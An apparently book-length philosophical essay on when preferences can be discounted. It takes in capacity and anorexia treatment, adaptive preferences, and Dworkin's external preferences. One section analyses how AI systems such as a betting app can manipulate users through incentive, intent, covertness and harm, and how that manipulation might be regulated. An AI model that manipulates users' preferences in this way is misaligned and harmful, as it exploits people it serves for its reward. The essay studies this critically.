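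Takimoto asked physicians who treat eating disorders about a short description of one patient who refuses treatment. In Japan, 23 percent of the 53 who replied thought the patient lacked capacity, compared with 32 percent of 85 in the UK and 35 percent of 85 in the US. Most of the others thought the patient's capacity was impaired but sufficient. The differences between countries could easily be due to chance. The disagreement within each country is more worrying because everybody read the same description, although it gave so few details that they may have imagined different patients.

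Many physicians who did not think the patient lacked capacity would still have overridden her refusal. Only 7 of 41 in Japan would have respected it, compared with 30 of 58 in the UK and 37 of 55 in the US. Takimoto concedes that the survey can't show which judgement comes first. Some doctors may find that a patient lacks capacity and conclude that she needs treatment, while others may want to treat her and so look for a reason to find that she lacks capacity.

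English judges have been more consistent. *Anorexia, Capacity, and Best Interests* (Clough, 2016) reviews three cases under the Act. In each, the judge found that a woman with severe anorexia lacked capacity because she couldn't weigh the relevant information. Hill Dickinson's *Anorexia nervosa and capacity* describes a 2023 judgment about a woman known as Beatrice, who was living on 260 calories a day. She knew she would certainly die if she continued, but the judge still found that she lacked capacity. Clough thinks the courts have come close to presuming that nobody with anorexia has the capacity to refuse feeding, which some lawyers consider incompatible with the UN disability convention. Judges don't always order treatment when they find incapacity. In Clough's three cases, the judge ordered it for one woman, known as E, but the judges in the other two decided that force-feeding would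 do more harm than good.

In E's case, the judge said her compulsion to avoid calories had become "the card that trumps all others". But many people without a mental illness also have one consideration that outweighs everything else. The religious woman who expects eternal suffering if she accepts a treatment has one, and this alone doesn't show that she has failed to weigh the decision. The judge must therefore have relied on something else about E's fear, such as its source or how strongly it controlled her.

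### Values that belong to the illness

For *Competence to make treatment decisions in anorexia nervosa*, Tan, Hope and colleagues (2006) interviewed ten patients aged 13 to 21 and eight sets of parents. They proposed that some of a patient's values are pathological, meaning that they come from the disorder rather than from the patient herself.

Suppose the woman values staying thin at 50 and staying alive at 20. If she can't have both, refusing food follows logically from those values, and an interviewer who checks only her reasoning will find nothing wrong. Suppose also that she valued thinness at 2 before she fell ill. Under Tan and colleagues' proposal, the other 48 comes from the anorexia, so a refusal that depends on it isn't fully hers. Hermann and colleagues add that the overvaluation of thinness tends to disappear when the disorder does, which is some reason to connect it to the disorder.

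This argument may be circular. The Open Justice Court of Protection Project's *Anorexia and the capacity to make decisions about nutritional intake* (2024) includes a comment from someone who observed a hearing about an articulate woman called Pam. The observer wondered whether any patient with anorexia could count as capable of deciding about treatment if the illness is so intertwined with decisions about food. The reply was that anorexia deeply affects thinking about food and weight but leaves thinking about other matters, such as money, relatively intact. That limits the presumption to food, but Pam's case was about food.

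The diagnostic criteria for anorexia make the problem worse. Yan, Yeo and colleagues (2026) summarise them in *Ethical issues related to restrictive practices for anorexia nervosa in young people*. A person has anorexia if she eats so little that her weight is low, misperceives her body, and either intensely fears gaining weight or persistently acts to prevent it. Her attitude to weight is therefore part of the evidence that she is ill, so explaining that attitude by her illness is somewhat circular.

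One can break the circle by finding evidence of the illness that doesn't depend on the value. For example, if starvation is keeping the value in place, the value should weaken as the woman regains weight. This prediction could be false, so it isn't circular. The evidence so far is mixed. Van Elburg and colleagues report that women with diminished capacity continued to score worse on appreciation over time, even when they gained weight. Appreciation isn't quite the same as valuing thinness, but the result suggests that regaining weight may not be enough to weaken the value. A defender could reply that the disorder outlasts the starvation, but if the only sign of this is that she still wants to be thin, the argument is circular again.

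Even proof that a mental illness caused a preference would not be enough to discount it. Someone who nearly dies of cancer may care less about money afterwards and more about her children. Her illness caused the change, but nobody would discount her new values for that reason. The value an anorexic patient places on thinness may seem different only because thinness is a terrible thing to die for. That judgement is reasonable, but it is about the content of the value, and a doctor who relies on it should admit that he is no longer asking only where the value came from.

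Takimoto recommends adding pathological values to capacity assessments, partly because doctors could then find impaired capacity in patients who refuse lifesaving treatment and avoid having to choose between saving them and respecting their decision. This reason is too convenient. The dilemma arises because some patients who seem able to decide are choosing to die, and a new criterion resolves it only if it identifies a real problem with how they decide.

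Many psychiatrists seem to treat anorexia as a special case. In the survey *Psychiatrists' attitudes towards autonomy, best interests and compulsory treatment in anorexia nervosa*, about 51 percent agreed that doctors should not use compulsory powers on patients who can make informed decisions, even if those patients are putting themselves at risk. But about 85 percent rejected the idea that doctors should refrain from using these powers when patients clearly believe that anorexia's advantages outweigh its disadvantages. These positions are consistent if such a belief shows that a patient can't make an informed decision, but whether it does is disputed.

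### When the illness has become part of the person

Hermann and colleagues cite research in which many people with anorexia themselves distinguished a real self from an anorexic self. A doctor who discounts the anorexic self's wishes can then claim to side with the patient. But others in the same research felt they had only one self, and that anorexia was part of it. In their case, the claim that a value belongs to the disorder and not to the person is much harder to understand, and harder still to prove.

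Elwyn (2023), in *A lived experience response to the proposed diagnosis of terminal anorexia nervosa*, describes an eating disorder that began at the age of eight and had lasted 23 years. Elwyn therefore had no adult values from before the illness for a doctor to consult. Elwyn also writes that the reason for not engaging in treatment was at times clinicians' repeated judgement that recovery was unlikely, rather than Elwyn's medical state or eating disorder behaviours. A doctor who attributed every refusal to anorexia would have missed this cause.

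Bergamin, Luigjes and colleagues (2022), in *Defining Autonomy in Psychiatry*, call a motive authentic if the person endorses it on reflection, and they suggest judging this over a long period of the person's life. A woman who is fully committed to thinness when she enters hospital may no longer endorse it after treatment. Judging over a long period helps if she has a stable outlook to which she eventually returns, but it helps less if her outlook depends on what happens to her. Treatment might leave her grateful for it, while ten more years of illness might leave her glad that nobody interfered.

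Yager and colleagues are right that patients' gratitude is also biased evidence, because only survivors can express it. They complain that clinicians remember the patients who thanked them for compulsory treatment and overlook the suffering of those who died despite it. In one series of 109 patients under legal compulsion, clinicians ended 24 percent of the orders because the treatment wasn't helping. Yager and colleagues do have a position to protect, since they are defending "terminal anorexia", a contested label for patients who choose to stop treatment.

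### Testing the ability to value

Harcarik and colleagues think that clinicians should ask whether a patient is able to value at all, rather than judge which values are acceptable. They would add this ability to the four that clinicians usually assess. It consists of having relevant values, having access to them, reasoning with them about what to do, and acting on the conclusion. In their example, somebody deciding whether to get a flu jab cares about his health, his household and avoiding a short trip to the clinic. These values come to mind, he decides that the first two matter more, and he goes to the clinic.

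Illness can interfere with each component. A severely depressed patient may not care whether she lives or dies, and refuse treatment only because she sees no reason to do anything. Another may be so terrified of needles that she can't draw on her own values, including her wish to be treated, when she decides. A patient with schizophrenia agrees to a pacemaker whenever a reassuring senior doctor is in the room and refuses it whenever a junior doctor comes to take him to surgery. A person with an addiction may decide not to use a drug and then be unable to stick to the decision.

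Several of these problems occur in anorexia. One patient whom Harcarik and colleagues quote desperately wanted to eat the melon her mother had brought to the hospital, but her hands shook and she couldn't. Other patients alternate between wanting help and wanting to escape it. In *How well does Anorexia Nervosa fit with personal values?*, four participants said they had trouble identifying their values, and one said she had lost track of the things she used to love. A doctor can recognise these difficulties without having an opinion about thinness, because the patients' own accounts show that something has gone wrong.

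A person fails the test only if their impairment is substantial and comes from some dysfunction of the mind or brain. The impairment has to be substantial because everyone sometimes acts against their better judgement, and most people with addictions still count as competent. Requiring a dysfunction protects people whose doctors might mistake unusual values for incapacity. The dysfunction doesn't have to be formally diagnosed, and a diagnosis alone is not enough for someone to fail.

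The test's most surprising result concerns a person who wants a surgeon to remove a healthy limb because it feels alien to him. His wish is a symptom of a recognised disorder. But he knows what he values, compares living in distress with living without the limb, and acts on his conclusion, so Harcarik and colleagues see no reason to think his ability to value is impaired. Under Tan and colleagues' proposal, the same wish would be suspect because it comes from a disorder.

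The woman with anorexia would probably pass too, if she is as clear and consistent as the example makes her. She has a value that comes readily to mind, and she reasons from it and acts on it. Harcarik and colleagues insist that no single verdict covers everyone with the illness, and hers seems to be a case where they would have to respect the refusal. Some people will take that as proof that the test is too weak, but if she passes, anyone who still wants to overrule her has to say openly that her value is bad or that it is bad for her.

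Harcarik and colleagues discuss Jennifer Hawkins's proposal that a person can lack capacity if there is good evidence that she is making a serious mistake about her own good and she has a condition known to make such mistakes more likely. This would probably cover the woman with anorexia. But people with certain diagnoses would lose much of the freedom to make unwise decisions, while everyone else would keep it.

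Testing the ability to value also faces practical objections. An observer can't easily distinguish a patient who has no values from one who can't access them, and patients may be wrong about their own motives. It can also be hard to tell a value from an obstacle to one. The fear of needles looks like an obstacle because the patient had said she wanted the treatment. A patient with a lifelong fear of being fat may have no such earlier wish to compare it with. Appelbaum argues that any new criterion should have to be shown to identify impaired patients, not flag unimpaired ones, and give the same result with different assessors. Harcarik and colleagues admit that they don't have such data yet.

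### What makes a desire disordered

The safeguard requires a way to tell a dysfunction from an unusual way of living. In the 1970s, the philosopher Christopher Boorse proposed a definition of disorder that was meant to involve no values. On his account, the function of a part of the body or mind is what it typically contributes to survival and reproduction in the species. A disorder is then an internal state that reduces some function below the level typical for people of the same age and sex. For example, a doctor can identify heart disease by measuring how well a heart pumps and comparing it with other hearts, without judging how anyone should live.

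Normal function is harder to measure in desires than in hearts. A wish never to have children works against reproduction, and a firefighter's willingness to enter burning buildings works against survival. If Boorse's definition counts these desires as disorders, it is too broad. Boorse could reply that a desire is healthy as long as the mechanisms that produced it work normally. That is more plausible, but it requires identifying the mechanisms behind the woman's wish to be thin and showing that hers work less well than other people's. Hunger and the perception of one's own body might be measurable in this way. The normal range for how much a person cares about her appearance is much less clear, and any cut-off would be partly conventional.

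In 1992 Jerome Wakefield defined a disorder as a harmful dysfunction, which explicitly includes a value judgement. A dysfunction is the failure of some internal mechanism to do what natural selection shaped it to do, and whether the result is harmful depends on the standards of the person's culture. Starving to death is harmful by almost any standard. But a woman who starved herself because such a mechanism had failed might not have a disorder if her community revered people who starved themselves for holiness.

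The evolutionary half of the definition is also hard to apply, because nobody can be sure what the relevant mechanisms evolved to do. Suppose we discovered that losing interest in food once helped starving people keep walking until they reached a place with more of it. The mechanism would then be doing what it evolved to do in the woman with anorexia, and on Wakefield's definition she might have no disorder. She would be in just as much danger, and hardly anyone would think the discovery settled whether to respect her refusal.

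Neither definition shows that others may discount a desire because a disordered mechanism produced it. A colour-blind man may prefer yellow jumpers because red ones look drab to him. His preference comes from a dysfunction on either account of function, but a shop would be wrong to send him red jumpers for his own good. The woman with anorexia differs from him because her preference may kill her, and treating that as decisive is a judgement about what matters in a life. Boorse himself held that calling something a disease doesn't settle whether anyone should treat it.

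The definitions are more useful for the limited purpose Harcarik and colleagues give dysfunction, which is to prevent doctors from disqualifying a person whose mind is working normally. This protection matters because psychiatry has a history of diagnosing desires that doctors disapproved of. But it also means that a clinical test gives no grounds for discounting the preference of the woman who wants no schooling, since her mind may have fitted her hopes to what was available, as healthy minds do.

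## Preferences produced by manipulation or deprivation

The woman who wants no schooling and the gambler could both pass every test so far. Neither need be ill, provided the gambler can stop betting when he decides to, and neither need be wrong about any fact. Their preferences seem suspicious because of how they formed. She grew up where hardly anybody went to school, and a betting app cultivated his habit. Several philosophers have therefore proposed judging a preference by its history. But every preference has outside causes, so having them can't be enough to discredit it. People get their taste in food, their politics and often their religion from whoever brought them up. The hard part is deciding which causes count against a preference.

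### Wanting to want something

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed a test based on a person's attitudes toward her own desires, regardless of how those desires arose. A smoker, for example, may want a cigarette and also want to be rid of the craving. On Frankfurt's view, a desire is fully a person's own if she endorses it, and it may not be if she would rather not have it or not act on it. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) calls these higher-order attitudes meta-preferences, and mentions people who have racist instincts and wish they didn't. It adds that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference. Someone who idly wishes he liked opera more than football still has good reason to go to the match.

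A gambler's desire to bet passes Frankfurt's test if he wants to keep it, and fails if he hates his evenings on the app and would get rid of the desire if he could. But the app might have produced his wish to keep the desire too. Suppose the software learned that customers bet more when they receive silver badges and invitations to an experts' club, and receiving them made the gambler proud of his habit. He now wants to bet and wants to go on wanting to. Checking whether he also approves of his pride wouldn't help, because the badges could have produced that approval as well.

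Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, describes a young woman raised in a very conservative society where women commonly go hungry so that their husbands and sons can eat more than they need. She prefers this arrangement, and none of her higher-order desires conflicts with it. She passes Frankfurt's test, but Enoch thinks the lack of inner conflict makes her less autonomous, since it shows how deeply the oppression has affected her. He considers a reply on Frankfurt's behalf, that no part of her opposes going hungry, so the hunger doesn't violate her will and her choice is as much her own as anybody's, however badly others treat her. Enoch would accept this reply only if no better account were available.

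### Learning where a preference came from

John Christman tried to repair the test by also considering the preference's history. In a version he published in 1991, a preference is a person's own if she would still accept it after reflecting on what caused it, even if she never investigates those causes.

Suppose the gambler learns from the company's records that it used software to test hundreds of offers on him, found that a free bet on the evening after a loss reliably brought him back, and sent him one every time. If he would feel used and want to be rid of the taste, his preference fails Christman's test, even if he was proud of it yesterday. This improves on Frankfurt's account, since the badges worked partly because he didn't know what they were for.

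People can also overreact to learning how they came to have a preference. A man might learn from his old diaries that he took up jazz only to impress somebody who later left him, and feel for a week that his record collection is a sham. That feeling seems a poor guide to whether he really likes jazz. Christman's test therefore needs a standard for good reflection other than the person's immediate reaction to the history.

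The woman who goes hungry is a harder case. If someone tells her that she prefers to eat less because everyone around her taught girls to, she may agree and say that her mother was right. She judges her upbringing by the values it gave her. Enoch thinks such cases count against any account of autonomy that depends only on what is in the person's mind, and he says Christman comes close to conceding the point. Christman has a reason to accept this problem, because he wants an account that people with different moral views could share, and such an account can't include a verdict on how her community treats women. Anyone who wants to discount her preference has to give up that neutrality and claim either that what she wants is bad or that somebody wronged her.

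### Sour grapes

Jon Elster coined the term "adaptive preference" in 1983, using the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox stops wanting the grapes because he can't have them, although he has learned nothing new about how they taste. Elster used the term only for unconscious changes of this kind. He called the deliberate version "character planning", as when a man who knows he will never be rich trains himself to enjoy cheap pleasures. He thought character planning was more compatible with autonomy.

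A choice made under constraint is easy to mistake for an adaptive preference. Enoch describes a teenager who would most like to be a composer, then a philosopher, then a lawyer. She discovers that she lacks the talent for composing and studies philosophy. She has not adapted her preferences, because she ranked philosophy above law before and still does. Her preference is adaptive only if she has come to rank philosophy above composing, so that she would now turn down a composer's career even if she acquired the talent. A person may also give up a goal because reaching it would demand too much, without ceasing to value it. A fox who could reach the grapes only by exhausting himself can sensibly leave them and still believe that they are sweet.

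So one needs to know why the woman wants no schooling. The nearest school may be three hours' walk away, and her family would lose her wages. In that case she has chosen the best of her bad options, and a free school next door would change her answer. Or she may believe that studying makes women infertile, which is the kind of false belief that the informed-preference tests already handle. She has an adaptive preference in the strict sense only if she would stay away from a good, free school next door because schooling was never available to people like her.

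The fact that she doesn't feel the lack isn't strong evidence either way. Enoch cites research in which people with permanent colostomy bags reported higher well-being than people with temporary ones. The permanent group had got used to the bag but would still have preferred life without it. The woman may likewise be content and still accept a place if offered one.

Enoch does find something irrational in a truly adaptive preference. In his example, someone offers you a lot of money to believe that the number of stars is even, which gives you a reason to want the belief but no evidence that it is true. Similarly, the fox has a reason to dislike the grapes, because disliking them would spare him frustration, but that reason has nothing to do with their taste. However, adapting may also be very good for a person. The teenager may be happier if she stops comparing philosophy with music, and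 people living under oppression may need to convince themselves that they want the only life open to them. So even if an adaptive preference is irrational in one respect, that isn't enough reason to discount it. The teenager's preference for philosophy is still her own, and it would be high-handed to ignore it just because she adopted it partly to avoid disappointment.

### When deprivation discredits a preference

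Serene Khader, a philosopher who has written about development work, counts a preference as adaptive if it is at odds with the person's basic flourishing, was formed in conditions that are bad for flourishing, and would probably change in better conditions. Her test doesn't require showing that the person is irrational or not in control of their choices.

The woman's preference not to go to school probably meets the first two conditions, at least if going without school means she can't read a contract or a medicine label. The third is a prediction that her preference would change in better circumstances. One could test it by opening a school and seeing whether women like her begin to attend, although pressure from officials to enrol would spoil the test, since pressure changes preferences too. A more basic problem arises if she is 70 and would keep her view in any circumstances anyone could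 offer. Her preference then fails the third condition and Khader's test no longer picks it out, although deprivation may have affected her more deeply than it affected a woman of 20 who would change her mind in a month. The condition is still useful for deciding what to do, because there is less to gain by setting aside a preference that better circumstances wouldn't change.

Enoch instead holds that a preference is less than fully autonomous if injustice towards the person shaped it in the appropriate way. He argues that a preference's content alone cannot make it non-autonomous. Where custom does not require wives to go hungry for their husbands, a woman might still do so purely out of love, and her choice could be her own. Preferences that someone gave her by unjust means would not be fully her own, even if they were better than her old ones. Similarly, if the fox in the fable had a right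 to the grapes and Aesop took them away, the fox's new distaste for them would not be fully autonomous.

An injustice can cause a preference without causing it "in the appropriate way". Suppose a kidnapper locks someone in a room for years with a piano and little else, and the victim comes to love playing. The victim wouldn't love it without the kidnapping, but the injustice is incidental to how that love developed, so Enoch sees no reason to discount it. He admits that he can't state the rule precisely and relies on people recognising such cases. He also holds that a preference is less autonomous the more serious the injustice was and the larger its part in producing the preference relative to other causes. A woman's preference against schooling may still be autonomous if she would have hated sitting in a classroom anyway, even though injustice would also have been enough to produce that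 preference.

The same woman could live in either of two villages. In the first, a landslide has cut off the valley for a generation, and nobody could have provided a school. In the second, the government built a school for boys and told everyone that girls had no use for one. She is equally content in both and gives the same answer. On Enoch's account, her preference is suspect only in the second village. In the first, it may have no autonomy deficit at all, as long as she has no conflicting higher-order desires. This result is strange as a judgment of what would be good for her, because being unable to read harms her equally in both villages. Enoch's test makes more sense as a way to tell whether other people have taken over a decision that should have been hers, so a designer who wants to know what would benefit her also needs Khader's first condition or something like it.

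According to Enoch, a person can make a preference her own even if it came from injustice. She might learn how it arose, recognise the injustice, and endorse the preference anyway. But her motives for endorsing it must not come from the same injustice, so the origin of those motives matters too.

Even if her preference fails his test, Enoch thinks that forcing her to go to school would violate her sovereignty, which is his term for having the last word about one's own life. He distinguishes this from nonalienation, which is living by one's own deep commitments. People normally have a reason to respect even a foolish choice because it expresses the chooser's commitments, and Enoch thinks this reason weakens, perhaps to nothing, when injustice produced those commitments. There may be other reasons to leave her alone, including the chance that interference will fail and the difficulty of knowing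 her history. If she is choosing the best of her bad options, the reason to respect her choice keeps its full force, and taking that option away without improving the others would only make things worse for her. The government could still build a school that she is free to ignore.

### Discrediting the poor and the devout

These tests can look like a way for comfortable people to dismiss what poor people tell them. Enoch replies that an autonomy deficit doesn't mean the woman lacks agency or isn't responsible for what she does, and that the fault lies with those who put her in that position. He also distinguishes whether a claim about her preference is true from whether anyone should announce it.

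The first answer clears her of blame, but her refusal still counts for less than the same refusal from a woman who grew up rich. She could reasonably find that insulting, even if told kindly that it wasn't her fault. The second answer may work for a philosopher, but a company that builds the test into software applies it to people whether or not it tells them. Enoch calls his own conclusion about interference harsh, and even dangerous.

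His test also treats the victims of injustice differently from its beneficiaries. He says that for a preference to fail, the injustice typically has to be towards the person who holds it. The husband in his example grew up in the same unjust society as his wife, and it taught him to expect more food than he needs. But that society wrongs her and not him, so his preference for the larger share passes the test while her preference for the smaller one fails. Unless something else disqualifies his preference, the test will reduce the weight of the victim's wishes and leave the beneficiary's unchanged.

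The preferences of devout people are hard to assess because people disagree about what counts as injustice. John Stuart Mill condemned Mormon polygamy but thought the state should not suppress it by force, since the women entered it voluntarily. Enoch thinks Mill should have looked into how they came to want it. But he acknowledges that liberals and many members of such communities disagree about whether raising girls there wrongs them. He suggests relying on clear injustices, which can be identified without a complete theory of justice. That works when a government bars girls from school, but not for a nun whose loving parents hoped from her birth that she would enter a convent. Her family thinks her parents gave her a vocation, though critics may think they deprived her of a choice.

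Injustice may still distort what people want, and accepting every preference at face value would favour whoever had been most successful at lowering other people's expectations. The objection is stronger against using the tests to overrule a particular person on thin evidence than against using them to decide where to offer more options, since a woman who really doesn't want the school can stay at home.

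### Four marks of manipulation

The gambler grew up with plenty of options, but somebody else's software cultivated his taste for betting. Whether that discredits the taste depends partly on what separates manipulation from ordinary influence, since teachers, friends and novels also change what people want. Franklin and colleagues distinguish preference change in general from permissible preference change and from manipulation, but they don't draw exact boundaries. On the account they discuss, learning and deliberate character planning are acceptable, while manipulation and induced addiction are not. To place the boundary, they appeal to people's preferences about how their own preferences form, or "preference-change preferences". They think people have strong reason to prefer methods that aren't manipulative, serve their interests and help them reach their own goals.

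The gambler's case looks like induced addiction, or something close to it, so the app's influence counts as illegitimate. But the appeal to preference-change preferences is less decisive than it seems, because he may have had no view about how software should influence his tastes before he installed the app, and the app may have influenced any view he formed afterwards.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) breaks manipulation down into incentive, intent, covertness and harm. It deals mainly with systems that manipulate people though nobody designed them to, and the betting app may well be one.

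A system has an incentive to change a person if doing so increases the reward it receives in training. In a causal diagram, the app has an incentive to increase the gambler's appetite for betting if a path runs from its offers to his appetite, and from his appetite to the bets that earn it reward. An app trained on a year of bets gains from making him keener next month, but one trained only to get a bet tonight does not. Developers could remove the incentive by changing what the system can do or what earns reward. They could also hide it by training the system with a deliberately false model in which offers have no effect on appetite. However, Carroll and colleagues point out that a system may not act on its incentives, and that a system with random settings could, with very low probability, manipulate someone without an incentive to do so.

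Intent is meant to separate systematic manipulation from such accidents. Carroll and colleagues say a system intends a behaviour if one can understand it as planning how the behaviour will affect some objective. They don't claim that the system has a mind, and they insist that its designers remain responsible. One definition they discuss requires that the system had alternatives, can observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause the result, and benefits from it. The betting app had other offers to send, can observe whether the gambler returns, and earns reward when he does. It is less clear whether the app foresaw anything. It may contain something like a model of a growing habit, or it may only have learned a correlation between certain offers and later bets. One could investigate by changing the conditions. If free bets stopped increasing his appetite for betting and the app switched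 to something else that did, that would be evidence of planning.

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change him. Carroll and colleagues argue that influence a person knows about is persuasion if he meaningfully agrees to it and coercion if he doesn't. If a gambler knows that he gets free bets but not that the software chose them to build a habit, the influence on him is partly covert.

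The claim about coercion is doubtful. Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, cite guilt trips, which can work on people who know what is happening. A gambler might understand why a betting app offers him a free bet, resent it, and still take it. The app would not have coerced him in the usual sense, because he could have put the phone down. Covertness is therefore a useful sign of manipulation but probably not a necessary part of it.

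Measuring the app's harm to the gambler means comparing his life with how it would have gone without the app. Say he loses £300 a month. If he would have lost £20 a month without any betting app, this one costs him £280. But if he would have installed a rival app and lost £290, it costs him only £10. Carroll and colleagues raise the same question about recommender systems, which could be compared with a competitor's system or with no platform at all. Comparing the gambler with his earlier self avoids the question of rival apps, but it treats every change in him as suspect, including what he learned from the news.

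Some researchers define manipulation as any intentional influence, whether or not it causes harm. Carroll and colleagues reply that this would condemn software that orders maths exercises so that pupils learn faster, even though such software is meant to change pupils and people can agree to it. This is a good reason to include harm in a definition meant for regulating systems, but it is less clearly relevant to judging a preference. Suppose an app had used the same concealed methods to make the gambler love long-distance running, and he was healthier for it. Most people would be less inclined to fine the company. But if bypassing his judgement discredits his love of betting, it equally discredits his love of running. If only the betting seems suspect, the objection is mainly to what betting does to him rather than to how he acquired the taste.

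### The European ban

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits some forms of manipulation outright. The 2021 draft banned "subliminal techniques" that distorted a person's behaviour and caused physical or psychological harm. It also banned systems that exploited the vulnerabilities of a specific group due to age or disability. In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a broader text that also covered purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques. To be banned, a technique had to have the aim or effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It also had to lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, in a way that caused or was likely to cause significant harm to them or others. Parliament also extended the clause on vulnerabilities to individuals, and added personality traits and economic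 situation. Negotiators later settled the final wording, and the Act became law in 2024.

Under Parliament's text, the gambler's losses could count as significant harm, whereas the 2021 draft required physical or psychological injury. He also makes bets he wouldn't have made without the app. It is much harder to say whether the app impaired his ability to make an informed decision. He knows the odds, and on any given evening he bets because he wants to, though his desire to gamble came from using the app months earlier.

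In their 2023 paper, Franklin and colleagues criticised Parliament's text for this kind of gap. The text protected behaviour but did not mention preferences, so a system could alter what people want and affect their behaviour much later without clearly breaking the rule. They proposed extending the ban to the purposeful distortion of preferences. They also recommended defining subliminal techniques broadly, to cover influence where the person is unaware of the attempt, of how it works, or of its effects on his decisions and values. This definition would cover the gambler, who sees the offers arrive but doesn't know how they work or how they affect his decisions and values.

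Their proposed account of an informed decision is less helpful. It says a decision is informed if the person understands his options, has accurate information, isn't manipulated, and knows how the AI is influencing him. But this becomes circular if a technique counts as manipulative because it impairs informed decisions. A court would need some independent sign of manipulation, such as covertness, to apply the definition.

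Such a ban also doesn't change preferences that already exist. If a regulator shut the app down, the gambler would still want to bet. A system that learns from his choices would have to treat that wish either as something to satisfy or as damage caused by the app.

### Arneson's pill

The philosopher Richard Arneson imagines that he is married to Sam, committed to his family and friends, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. Someone offers him a pill that would immediately replace all his desires with desires for casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. The new desires would be much easier to satisfy, so more of his desires would be satisfied over his lifetime. If a person's life goes better the more satisfied desires it contains, he should take the pill.

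If his life would score 70 for satisfied desires without the pill and 90 with it, the pill looks like a gain of 20. But the 90 comes entirely from desires that the pill creates. Judged by what he cares about when he is offered the pill, he loses his marriage, his friends and his work, and gets nothing he wants in return. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* uses a modified case in which the pill replaces his desires with a passion for reading science, and argues that taking it would be worse for him if he prefers to honour his attachments. The objection therefore doesn't depend on the new life being vulgar.

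One could reply that people often misjudge their own good. A teenager who won't save for his old age neglects wishes he will later have, and others can fairly point this out. According to the essay, Arneson's situation is different. The teenager will grow old whatever he decides, but if Arneson refuses the pill, the desires it would have given him never exist, so he isn't neglecting anybody's wishes, including his own. A rule against drugging people without their consent doesn't solve the problem either, because others would still have to believe that forcing the pill on him would be better for him.

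One might also say that the two lives are too different to compare. Arneson remarks that, if so, we should be neither glad nor sad for a friend who swallowed the pill by accident. Such neutrality is hard to accept in the case of Sam's husband.

The essay's solution is to favour satisfying the preferences people have while staying neutral about creating new preferences in order to satisfy them. On this view, the betting app does not benefit the gambler by giving him a taste for betting and then supplying the bets. Derek Parfit made the point with an imagined drug whose only effect is to give a person a strong desire for another dose every morning. Someone with a ready supply would satisfy thousands of these desires but hardly seem better off.

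This is harder to say once the desire exists. If the gambler now badly wants to bet on the match and the stake is a pound, letting him do it may well be kinder than refusing, just as a friend of Parfit's addict has some reason to hand her the morning dose. But the company can't count each bet as a benefit it has provided. Its decision should be compared with a life in which he never acquired the taste, while a friend of his has to start from the life he has now.

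Strict neutrality about new preferences goes too far in other cases, such as that of the person who would love pineapple if he tried it. If the woman who wants no schooling went to school and came to love novels, a strictly neutral view couldn't count her new love of novels as a benefit in itself. The essay considers a compromise in which new preferences count only if the gain passes some threshold. With a threshold of 50, for example, Arneson's gain of 20 wouldn't justify the pill, but a whole education might justify the change it makes in the woman. The author rejects this compromise because it still imposes too much on people. It would also be a poor safeguard against a very effective pill, since making a person want only what is free and plentiful could push the gain above almost any threshold.

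## The egalitarian test: which preferences are compatible with equal standing

The man who wants a rival group to go without medical treatment can pass every test so far, since he need not be ill, misinformed or manipulated. An egalitarian test would exclude his preference because satisfying it means giving some people less on account of who they are.

"Egalitarian test" does not seem to be an established name, but philosophers have defended two ideas that fit it. The first is that a preference doesn't count if counting it would deny somebody equal standing. The second is that whatever standard people use to sort preferences, they have to apply it in the same way to everybody, whether or not they have a diagnosis.

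### One treatment and two onlookers

Suppose a clinic has one course of treatment left. Ana wants it with a strength of 6, and Ben wants it with a strength of 4. Two healthy onlookers want Ana's group to go without, with a strength of 2 each. If the clinic counts every preference, Ben gets the treatment by 8 (4 + 2 + 2) to 6. If it leaves out the onlookers, Ana gets it by 6 to 4. In the first case, Ana loses because two people who don't need the treatment would rather her group didn't have it.

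In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called preferences about what one does or gets oneself "personal", and preferences about what other people do or get "external". BLTC Research's *Preference* summarises his argument that only personal preferences should count. If everyone is to count equally, officials should weigh my wish to be rich and your wish to be rich, but not my wish that you be poor, because that would count me twice. In the clinic, counting external preferences would give Ben three preferences in his favour and Ana only one.

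H. L. A. Hart, another legal philosopher, attacked this argument in *Between Utility and Rights* (1979; reprinted in Nino, *Rights*, 1992). Hart pointed out that nobody's preference enters the sum twice. The clinic has four people and four numbers, and Ben's own preference is still 4. Ignoring an onlooker's disinterested preference would undercount that person, which seems no better than double counting. Hart was right about the arithmetic, so if the clinic shouldn't count the onlookers, it needs a reason other than double counting.

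### Dworkin's argument from contradiction

Dworkin offered another reason in *Is There a Right to Pornography?* (1981), starting from the appeal of utilitarianism. In the version he discusses, governments should satisfy as many preferences as possible. He thought this view owed its appeal to an "egalitarian cast", since it weighs everybody's preferences by their intensity alone, regardless of whose they are.

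Suppose that many people adore Sarah and want her preferences to count double. A constitution that gave her double weight would be plainly unfair. But if officials follow a neutral constitution and count her admirers' wishes about her, she still gets much more than she otherwise would.

A utilitarian could reply that the officials take no view on whether Sarah deserves more and only record that her admirers will be disappointed if she doesn't get it. Dworkin answers with the example of a Nazi who wants Jews to have less because they are Jews. A utilitarian can be neutral between people who like poetry and people who like push-pin, a simple game, because his theory of justice doesn't favour either. But he can't be neutral about the Nazi's preference. He adds up preferences because he thinks everyone's count equally, and the Nazi denies this. He would have a duty both to defeat the Nazi's view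 and to help satisfy the preference based on it.

This argument doesn't depend on double counting, so Hart's arithmetical objection doesn't affect it. It also supplies a fairly clear rule, which is to exclude any preference that amounts to a rival answer to the question of how much each person counts. The rule excludes the onlookers' preference and that of Sarah's admirers, although the admirers act out of affection. The clinic can apply it without calling anyone's preference ignoble, which matters because Dworkin thinks that discounting preferences as ignoble is itself a failure to treat people as equals.

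The argument applies only to those who add up preferences because they think people are equals. Dworkin admits that a more modest utilitarian could avoid it by using the sum only to choose between political theories, giving the Nazi and his opponents each a say. A designer whose system simply averages what its users want may be relying on this modest version without realizing it. If so, she can claim that everyone had a say in the result, but not that the result is just.

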